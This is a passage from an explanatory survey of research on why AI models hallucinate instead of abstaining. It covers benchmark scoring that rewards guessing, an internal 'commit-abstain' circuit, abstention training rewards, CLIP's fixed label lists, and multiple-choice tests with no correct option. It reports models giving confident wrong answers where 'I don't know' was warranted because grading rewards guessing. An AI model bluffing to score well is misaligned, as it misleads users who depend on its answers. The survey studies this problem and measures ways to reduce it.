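Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is accurate only for very large collections. With δ = 0, the formula gives a minimum of about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion. They also describe an algorithm whose error rate is close to s, the share of facts that appear once, so the bound could not be much stronger. They say experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship.

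The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many facts are missing from it altogether. The model may well have memorised the facts that appear once, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

Some errors have causes other than missing facts. Models have often invented titles of books and articles, even though real titles usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

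A model can also fail because of how it represents its input. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The right answer, 1, was easy to express, but the model received the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

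Kalai and colleagues dispute other researchers' claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Their theorem applies to models that remain calibrated to their training text, and later training can change that calibration. They also point out that a program could answer questions using a database and a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else, though it would avoid errors by answering very few questions. They cite proofs by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce some valid text.

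### Grading that rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this stage because of how researchers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns none.

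In one study of ten widely used benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that abstaining would get 3 or 4, less than a reply rated fair despite factual errors.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, a less reliable model can score higher on accuracy than a more reliable one. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on it, first with the questions alone and then with an added statement that only correct answers would earn credit.

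| Model | Instruction | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | Only correct answers count | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | Only correct answers count | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

Without the instruction, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. With it, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and became slightly more accurate than o4-mini. Only about 9% of its additional answers were right, so it had mostly been withholding wrong answers.

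Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. To make answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points, which is 1 point when t is 0.5 and 3 points when t is 0.75. This is Chow's rule with the penalty stated in the prompt.

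In February 2026, they tested whether this would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers a question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives average scores on SimpleQA without and with this method.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
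|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowered every model's plain accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. It raised every score under open rubrics, but a penalty was enough to favour the method even when the question didn't mention the penalty. Where the rule stated no penalty, the researchers used a different method, in which the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the small gains there don't show that abstaining helps.

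Stating the rule raised most of the original scores under a penalty of 1, which suggests that models can adjust to the penalty. But they didn't adjust enough under penalties of 3 and 9, where all four models scored below zero without the method and would have done better by never answering.

These results show that common tests reward guessing, but they don't show how much of the guessing the tests cause. Measuring that would require training similar models under different scoring rules. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions and o4-mini on 3%, though both come from the same company, which reports results on many of the same benchmarks. Developers evidently have considerable freedom over how often their models abstain, despite the leaderboards.

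Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so performance with open rubrics may not carry over to ordinary use. Their three categories also leave out hedged replies such as "probably in autumn". Search engines can supply missing facts, but when a search finds nothing, ordinary grading still rewards a guess.

### The choice at the first token

Vy Nguyen (not the Nguyen who studied fooling images), Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this choice inside the models in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from five families, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The unanswerable questions in KUQ have no known answer, those in SQuAD 2.0 ask for something missing from the accompanying passage, and those in MuSiQue lack a document needed to answer them.

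The researchers collected 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown", "Cannot" and "I". Just before a model writes its first token, they compute the margin

Δ = highest logit among all other tokens − highest logit among the 17 abstention tokens

A positive margin Δ means that the model's leading answer token is more probable than its leading abstention token. On one unanswerable question, a Qwen model had a margin of 3.25, which made the answer token e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable. If a program always picks the most probable token, the sign of Δ determines which kind of token comes first. The sign also matched whether the full reply answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions began like an answer but then abstained.

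The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91 across the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Yet it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. (Elsewhere the paper gives an average of 29.6%.) It also favoured abstaining on 32% of the answerable questions, an error that a general push towards "I don't know" would have made more common.

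A model's final features are a sum of contributions from many components, and Nguyen and colleagues used this to find which components produce the margin. They gave each one an adjustable gate and trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They did this once with an added pressure to open every gate and once with a pressure to close them all. The components whose gates resisted the pressure, a median of 5.2% of the total, form what they call the commit-abstain circuit. They report that components promoting an answer tend to act in earlier layers, while those promoting abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the result.

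The interventions support a causal role for these components as a group, but the evidence for the two labels is weaker. The gating method sorts components by how their contributions differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, so it labels a component "abstention-promoting" if it adds more to Δ on unanswerable questions, even if it pushes towards answering on both kinds. Removing the "abstention-promoting" components did make models answer more often. But removing the "commitment-promoting" ones also turned 31.7% of abstentions into answers and only 3.4% of answers into abstentions, the reverse of what their name suggests. Nguyen and colleagues explain that without the "commitment-promoting" components, the margin no longer separates the two kinds of question well.

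Amplifying the abstention components to up to three times their normal strength cut wrongly attempted questions from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised wrongly withheld ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even at 1,000 times the normal strength, some wrong attempts remained. That result is the paper's main evidence that the abstention signal is weak, but such extreme amplification overwhelms nearly everything else in the model and may reveal little about how the model normally works.

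The evidence that models contain unused information about answerability is stronger. A small network trained on the circuit's contributions classified 81% of questions correctly, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin, and it wrongly withheld answers to only 13% of the answerable questions. A network trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit was also right on only 69%. However, HaMI, an earlier method that uses a model's full internal features, reached 79%, so the information isn't confined to the circuit.

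Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the failure is one of control, not knowledge. Their study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which are the subject of the theorem about birthdays. A model may contain a clear signal that a passage lacks the answer but none that the date it gives for a stranger's birthday is wrong.

### Training a model to abstain

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) changed the training reward so that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and "I don't know" earned an adjustable amount r. Answering then earns more on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on four-option medical exam questions, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option, and tested it on about 100 other questions.

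| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Withheld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, no abstention option | – | 67.5 | 32.5 | – |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

With r = −0.5, even a random guess among four options reaches the threshold, and the model never abstained. With r = 0.3, wrong answers fell by 22 percentage points, but right answers fell by almost 20. Of the answers it still gave, 82% were right, up from 67.5%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a wrong answer is.

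A smaller Granite model, with 2 billion parameters, reacted more sharply, withholding 7% of its answers at r = −0.25, 78% at 0, and all of them at 0.3. Because it had been right less than half the time, it scored higher by abstaining on every question than by answering them all. A better-trained model would still have answered the questions it reliably got right.

On mathematics problems without answer options, training the Granite model with the reward alone produced no abstentions. The model could output "I don't know", but before training it had done so on only about 0.03% of the problems. Training sampled eight replies to each problem and strengthened those that received a higher reward than the others. At the initial rate, an abstention would appear among the eight replies for about one problem in 400, which was too rare for training to reinforce it.

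Jha and colleagues therefore first trained the model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers. After this step and the reward training, the model abstained on 39% of problems, answered 35% correctly and got 26% wrong. With the reward training alone, it had answered 66% correctly and got 34% wrong. Teaching the model to abstain thus reduced wrong answers by 8 percentage points and correct answers by 31. Replacing answers at random may have contributed to this, because it teaches a model to abstain regardless of whether it can solve the problem. But replacing only the answers to problems the model had got wrong worked even worse. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of abstentions in that training set, about 60%.

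An instruction can also increase abstention without any training. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) told GPT-4o to abstain when it lacked evidence. In a small test of 50 questions, the share of questions it should have declined but answered fell from 30% to zero, though it also withheld one of the ten answers it should have given. The older GPT-3.5-turbo followed the instruction less reliably. In another test, it abstained on only 62 of 100 questions, all of which it should have declined.

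### Benchmarks for abstention

That further test contained no answerable questions, so a program that printed "I don't know" every time would have scored 100%. A useful benchmark for abstention has to include both answerable and unanswerable questions, and report how often a model answers the unanswerable ones and how often it abstains on the answerable ones. The calibration error that some benchmarks report can't replace these measures because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model could answer every question wrongly, state a confidence of 0% each time and have no calibration error.

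Kirichenko and colleagues introduced AbstentionBench in 2025 to test models on unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues summarise its findings together with those of RefusalBench, a 2026 test of models that answer from supplied documents, and a third evaluation. In their summary, even leading models fail to abstain reliably when a question concerns an unknown future, rests on a false premise, lacks necessary context or is too vague. They add that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solves the problem.

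Some developers have begun to report scores that penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues mention the net score in Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Under this score, a model does better on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold may suit a quiz but would be far too low for a question about the safe load of a lift.

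## Answer lists supplied at the time of use

A language model can write "I don't know", but many programs ask it to pick from a list of options. Some image models also choose from a list that the user supplies with each input, instead of from answers fixed before training. The possible answers can then change between requests, and whether they include a right one depends on the person or program that wrote the list.

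### How CLIP gets its labels

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and a contrastive loss trained them to give a photograph and its own caption similar features. To classify a photograph, a program uses them like this:

1. The user lists some names, such as "cat", "dog" and "truck".
2. The program puts each name into a sentence, such as "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector.
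3. The image encoder turns the photograph into a vector of the same length.
4. The program computes the cosine similarity between the photograph and each sentence, and multiplies it by about 100 to get a logit.
5. A softmax turns the logits into shares, and the argmax picks a name.

CLIP uses the text vectors in place of the last layer's weights, so it computes these weights from the category names instead of learning them from labelled photographs, as an ordinary classifier must. People can therefore apply the network to any image classification benchmark by providing the names of its categories, as OpenAI's announcement *CLIP* explains.

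Suppose a photograph of an aeroplane has these similarities to four names. The table shows the shares with and without "aeroplane" on the list.

| Name | Similarity | Share, three names | Share, four names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.19 | 0.017 | 0.0001 |
| Dog | 0.20 | 0.047 | 0.0003 |
| Truck | 0.23 | 0.936 | 0.007 |
| Aeroplane | 0.28 | – | 0.993 |

If the list lacks the word "aeroplane", CLIP labels the picture of the aeroplane "truck" with a share of 94%, although "truck" is only slightly more similar to the picture than "dog" is. Adding "aeroplane" to the list corrects the answer without new training.

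CLIP also avoids a problem of narrow last layers, which can leave some labels unable to score highest for any input. Cosine similarity treats every text vector as having length 1, so the vectors lie on a sphere, and any vector with its own direction is outside the convex hull of the others. Its name can therefore score highest for some image features, however long the list is, though the image encoder may never produce those features.

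*Multimodal Foundation Models* (Li, Gan and colleagues, 2023) lists CLIP among the models that convert closed-set vision tasks into open-set ones. CLIP's vocabulary is open because the user may name anything, but in each request CLIP must still choose one of the names it was given. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) therefore redefines the closed-set assumption for such models as the assumption that the user's list contains every class that will appear, whatever the training data contained.

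### Taking the right name off the list

To test what happens when this assumption fails, Miller and colleagues gave six image–text classifiers each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures twice. The list of possible answers held all 1,000 class names the first time, but left out the correct one the second time. Every answer in the second round was therefore wrong, regardless of the model's quality. The test measures whether a confidence score can separate these errors from the correct answers in the first round.

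The table gives each model's best result from up to three scores: the largest share, the entropy of the shares, and the raw similarity. SigLIP has only one score, which comes from a sigmoid. Precision is the percentage of accepted answers that are correct, at the threshold that accepts 95% of the correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy with the full list (%) | AUROC | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
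| CLIP | 62.1 | 0.802 | 46.2 |
| CoCa | 63.4 | 0.805 | 46.8 |
| ALIGN | 65.2 | 0.810 | 48.1 |
| SigLIP | 75.7 | 0.810 | 52.1 |
| ImageBind | 76.8 | 0.843 | 56.3 |
| LanguageBind | 78.5 | 0.854 | 58.4 |

About half of the answers that pass the threshold are wrong. Without a threshold, CLIP's precision would be 38%, because it gave 31,023 correct answers in the first round and 50,000 wrong ones in the second. The threshold raises precision by only eight points, because it keeps about 29,500 correct answers but also accepts about 34,300 wrong ones, or 69% of all the wrong answers. For LanguageBind, it accepts 53% of the wrong answers. A strict threshold is no better, because even the best model had to reject almost 89% of its correct answers to reach a precision of 95%.

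Precision depends on how often the right name is missing from the list, and in these trials it was missing half the time. Suppose instead that a user gives CLIP 10,000 pictures and the list lacks the right name for only 100 of them. At the same threshold, CLIP would return about 5,800 correct answers and only about 70 errors caused by missing names. Miller and colleagues' supplementary results imply that far more errors, about 2,700, would occur on pictures whose right name was on the list.

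The test is also severe because some of the remaining labels are nearly right. ImageNet has separate classes for toy, miniature and standard poodles, so removing "toy poodle" leaves two names that many people would accept. The test counts a confident "miniature poodle" for a toy poodle as the same kind of error as a confident "truck" for an aeroplane.

For the five models with several scores, the shares separated errors from correct answers better than the raw similarity did. CLIP's AUROC was 0.797 with the largest share and 0.722 with the similarity. SigLIP did no better than ImageBind, which has similar accuracy and uses a softmax. SigLIP instead uses a sigmoid to train on separate yes-or-no decisions about whether a picture and a text belong together, which might be expected to make the level of its scores more meaningful. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to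 show what the sigmoid contributes.

Miller and colleagues also tested seven object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name each one. Most have a built-in "background" answer for boxes that contain nothing on the list. On 4,952 photographs, each tested with the names of its labelled objects removed from the list, the detectors still returned between about 113,000 and 1.5 million named boxes. Many had low scores, but at the score threshold that kept 95% of correct boxes, precision was at most 21.9%.

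### Longer lists

A list of every noun in the language would always contain the right name, but Miller and colleagues found that lengthening the list reduced both accuracy and the ability to tell correct answers from errors. They added names from WordNet, a large dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, choosing names that were related to the ImageNet classes but were not their closest relatives.

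Adding names to the list makes a wrong answer more likely. If each added name had an independent 0.1% chance of being chosen over the right one, the right name would still be chosen after 1,000 additions only 37% of the time. Real names aren't independent, and most have no chance of being chosen when the picture is clear, but a longer list still increases the risk of error.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, measured the effect on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. They first gave each model the five names from a picture's own group, then added the other groups one at a time, with their pictures. The table shows accuracy with five names and average accuracy across all stages, from five names to 100. Accuracy with all 100 names must be lower than this average.

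| Model | Five names (%) | Average as the list grows (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | 68.3 | 55.4 | −12.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 78.0 | 69.6 | −8.4 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 79.7 | 72.6 | −7.1 |
| CoOp, ViT-B/16 | 83.6 | 76.9 | −6.7 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that such models "are not truly open", but the last row weakens this conclusion. CoOp is a version of CLIP that adjusts the wording around the names using 16 labelled pictures of every class. None of the classes is new to it, yet its accuracy falls almost as much. Choosing among 100 options is harder for any classifier than choosing among five. Most of the decline is therefore probably not specific to names that CLIP has to handle without labelled examples, though it does show that accuracy on a short list is a poor guide to accuracy on a long one.

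In another experiment, Ren and colleagues kept the pictures the same and lengthened the list of names. With five insect names, CLIP labelled 81.2% of the insect pictures correctly. Adding the other 95 names reduced this to 57.0%, although the right name was on the list throughout. Accuracy fell by only about half a point for flowers, but by 21 points for medium-sized mammals. Just three names chosen to cause errors were enough to reduce accuracy severely.

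Ren and colleagues trace these errors to the text vectors. The image features usually match the right name, but the vectors for different names lie so close together that a wrong name needs only a slightly higher score to be chosen. This fits Rozumnyi and colleagues' finding that the newer SigLIP 2 separated unlisted objects from the ImageNet classes far better once it was given the objects' true names. A good list can therefore help a great deal, but someone has to know which names to include.

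### Nonsense words as a way to say "none"

A list can also include entries added only to match unfamiliar pictures. Miller and colleagues added random strings of two to eight letters, such as "braxl", and treated a picture as unknown if one of them ranked first. The table shows the effect of adding 2,500 strings.

| Model | Wrong names given, of 50,000 | Accuracy with the full list (%) | Precision at 95% recall (%) |
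|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50,000 → 35,092 | 62.1 → 57.3 | 46.2 → 49.8 |
| SigLIP | 50,000 → 26,110 | 75.7 → 69.0 | 52.1 → 60.2 |
| ImageBind | 50,000 → 22,872 | 76.8 → 68.4 | 52.8 → 66.1 |
| LanguageBind | 50,000 → 21,230 | 78.5 → 69.1 | 54.7 → 68.2 |

The strings removed 27,000 of ImageBind's wrong names and about 4,200 of its correct ones, or more than six errors for every correct answer lost. CLIP's ratio was about the same, but its precision hardly improved. The strings mostly removed low-confidence errors in CLIP, which a threshold would have removed anyway, while in ImageBind they also removed some high-confidence errors.

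Some strings worked much better than others, and "awy" was especially effective with ImageBind. Miller and colleagues also tried random vectors in place of words passed through the text encoder. With 2,500 of these, SigLIP gave only 2,258 wrong names, but its accuracy fell to 21.1%. Unlike a "none" class trained on examples, neither method requires pictures of unlisted things. The developer still has to find by trial how many entries to use with a given model.

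### Letting the model write the name

A model that receives a picture and writes text doesn't need a list of names. It can call the aeroplane "aeroplane", "jet" or "Boeing 747", or write that the picture is too blurred to tell. Ren and colleagues tested only models that match pictures with supplied names, but they mention models that generate text as another way to get an open vocabulary.

Letting a language model write the name removes the missing-label problem, but it brings back the risk that the model will guess when it could admit uncertainty. It also makes the most probable answer harder to define. Suppose a model gives "aeroplane" and "airplane" a probability of 0.25 each, "jet" 0.2 and "truck" 0.3. A program that returns the single most probable reply would print "truck", although 70% of the probability belongs to correct names. Adding up the probabilities of names that mean the same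 thing would fix this, but someone would have to decide which names those are.

Anyone who grades free answers must also decide which ones to accept. A program that accepts only "aeroplane" would mark "jet" wrong, and one that accepts any true description would give full marks for "object". Developers could make grading easy by converting each written name to the closest entry on a fixed list. But if the list contained only "cat", "dog" and "truck", a correct "aeroplane" would be replaced with one of those three wrong names.

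A user can also list the options in the question, asking whether the picture shows a cat, a dog or a truck. An ordinary chat model could still reply that it shows an aeroplane. Text makes it easier to study whether models give unlisted answers, because researchers already have thousands of multiple-choice questions from which they can remove the right answer.

### Multiple-choice questions with no right option

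Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested this with mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a widely used benchmark with up to ten options per question. They removed the correct option and let the model either pick one of the other nine or answer "ABSTAIN". They told the model to abstain if none of the choices was correct, and that it would score 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

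Removing the labelled answer can leave another correct answer among the options. In one question about the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, the options include both 1:04, the labelled answer, and 15:60. Kim and Jung excluded 72 questions with a possible second answer and 47 with doubtful labels, which left 1,118.

A model might pick a wrong option just because it never knew the answer. Kim and Jung therefore separately analyzed the questions that a model had answered correctly in all three runs of the original test. The table shows the percentage of wrong picks after the right option was removed.

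| Model | Accuracy on the original questions (%) | Wrong picks, all questions (%) | Wrong picks, reliably solved questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 20.7 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1 | 52.2 | 45.5 |

GPT-5 picked a wrong option on about one in ten questions that it had reliably solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 on about one in five. The last column can't be used to rank the models, because each has its own set of solved questions. GPT-5 also ran at low reasoning effort and Claude Sonnet 5 at medium, and more time to reason might change both figures.

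Some of the remaining errors may come from flawed questions. Before the exclusions, GPT-5's figure was 13.5%, so removing about a tenth of the questions eliminated about a quarter of its wrong picks. Two language models helped screen the questions before people made the final decisions, and Kim and Jung acknowledge that some ambiguity may remain.

### What the wording changed and the penalty did not

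Kim and Jung varied the instruction and the penalty separately for six of the models. One instruction only explained the scoring rule and asked the model to maximise its expected score. Another told it to abstain when unsure. The third, from the main test, said that all the options might be wrong. The table gives the percentage of wrong picks on reliably solved questions.

| Model | Scoring rule only | "If unsure" | "If none is correct" |
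|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2 | 32.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1 | 48.2 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7 | 65.0 | 45.5 |

Telling Gemini that all the options might be wrong cut its wrong picks by more than two thirds. Telling it to abstain when unsure had no such effect, perhaps because the model's confidence in its calculation was high and it answered as if the list had to include the result.

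The size of the penalty made almost no difference. GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option in 13.1% of cases with a penalty of 0.5 points, 12.8% with 1 point and 13.2% with 2 points. Kim and Jung take this as evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on a particular penalty.

All three penalties were mild, however. Under Chow's rule, a model should pick an option when its chance of being right is above 11%, 20% or 33%, depending on the penalty. A model that thought an option had a 40% chance of being right should therefore pick it in every version of the test, and one that had ruled out all nine options should always abstain. The decision should change between versions only for options with probabilities between 11% and 33%. A penalty of 99 points would have been a much better test of whether models respond to the size of the penalty.

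Wrong picks were more common outside mathematics. On 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option in 42.2% of the cases it had reliably solved. These questions came from a different benchmark and had only three options left, so subject matter may not explain the whole difference. It may still contribute, because a model can calculate a mathematical result and check whether it is among the options, whereas a remaining option in history or law may be partly true.

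### Offering "none of the above"

In Kim and Jung's test, models could abstain instead of choosing a listed option. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) made abstaining one of the options. They replaced the correct answers to questions from MMLU, an older four-option benchmark, with "None of the above", and report that the scores of 28 language models fell by 30% to 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 90.1% to 60.3%, and DeepSeek-V3 fell slightly less, from 90.8% to 65.7%.

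When the same words replaced a wrong option, the models did about as well as usual, so the problem is that they fail to choose the phrase when it is correct, not that its presence confuses them. The wording matters here too, since GPT-4o-mini was right 47.6% of the time with "None of the above" but only 37.6% with "Answer not found".

Accuracy again fell least in mathematics. In the analysis by subject, it fell by 18% in college mathematics and by 66% in business ethics. The figures in the abstract are 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics.

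Some of these losses may come from questions where one of the remaining options is also reasonable. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question about an unborn vertebrate whose answer is "a fetus". Without that option, a reasonable person might choose "an embryo". They used GPT-4o to exclude such questions and checked a sample of 200 by hand. They report 72.4% agreement with people and a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because kappa corrects agreement for chance and can't be higher than the uncorrected figure.

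Decision models are a new kind of system that returns a probability for each option on a supplied list instead of writing text. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) studied three of them: Jev from TypeSafe AI, Liquid d1 from Liquid AI, and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. Munot built lists without a correct option and added "none of the above". The table shows how often, in per cent, the models chose "none of the above".

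| Task and wrong options | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a software tool; random tools | 95 | 98 | 93 |
| Choose a passage that supports an answer; random passages | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Choose a passage that supports an answer; related passages | 84 | 88 | 79 |
| Choose the human rights articles violated in a court case | 37 | 7 | 17 |

The models almost always reject a list of irrelevant options, but they rarely reject a list of legal articles when the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of any of them. Rejecting the legal list takes more than recognizing that an option is off topic, because the facts of a case can make a violation look plausible. The court also found at least one violation in most of the collection, 847 of 1,000 cases.

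Jev and Liquid d1 answered every list that lacked "none of the above", with average confidence between 0.49 and 0.87 depending on the task. GPT-6 Luna Decisions often refused such lists. It refused 46% of all the lists of random options, including some that offered "none of the above". Munot resent one refused request several times, changing one thing each time. The model answered when the change added a fitting passage or "none of the above" to the list, or made the question suit one of the passages. A refusal can therefore serve as an abstention when the list doesn't offer one, though it comes with no explanation.

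The order of a list can affect a model's answer even when all the options are identical. Munot tested three models on three tasks with lists of five identical copies of a correct option, each of which should get a probability of 0.2. Liquid d1 chose the first copy in at least 97% of cases and GPT-6 Luna Decisions in at least 76%. The average gap between the highest and lowest probabilities given to the copies ranged from 17 to 79 percentage points across the models and tasks. The probability such a model gives an option depends on the other options in the list and their order, so a fixed threshold is an unreliable way to decide whether the option is correct.

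### Poor judgement or compliance with the format

The program around CLIP always returns the closest name on the list it is given, so when CLIP labels an aeroplane "truck", the label doesn't reflect a judgement that the name fits. A wrong choice by a language model that could have abstained is harder to interpret. A multiple-choice question normally implies that one option is right, so a model that picks the closest may only be following this convention.

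People also tend to choose from the list they are given. Tam and colleagues cite a study by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average scores fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. They also mention research showing that eyewitnesses tend to identify someone in a line-up even when they should identify nobody.

The effect of Kim and Jung's instructions supports this explanation for many of the wrong picks. Gemini 3.0 Flash answered the same questions in each condition, and most of its errors disappeared once the instruction cancelled the usual assumption. Training can also weaken the habit. Tam and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on pairs of right and wrong replies, including questions whose answer was "None of the above". Its accuracy on new questions of that kind rose from 28.5% to 57.7%. When the phrase was a wrong option,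 accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, so the model had partly just become more likely to choose it. But average accuracy over the two kinds of question rose by ten points, so avoiding the phrase had caused more errors before training than choosing it too readily did afterward.

Compliance can't easily explain why models still picked some wrong options after being explicitly told to abstain. It also doesn't explain why Munot's models used "none of the above" for irrelevant passages but seldom for legal cases. In the legal cases, the models seem to have judged a wrong option to be right.

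A model may reliably solve a question without knowing the answer. Suppose it estimates a result as roughly 41 and picks the closest option, 42, which is correct. It will do this every time, so the question counts as solved. After Kim and Jung remove 42, the same method leads it to 38. The model has not made a new mistake, because it had always relied on the list for part of the answer.

Researchers could separate these cases by asking each question a third time, without options. If a model then writes 42 but had picked 38 from the list, it followed the format rather than its own result. If it writes "about 40", the original score overstated what it could work out.
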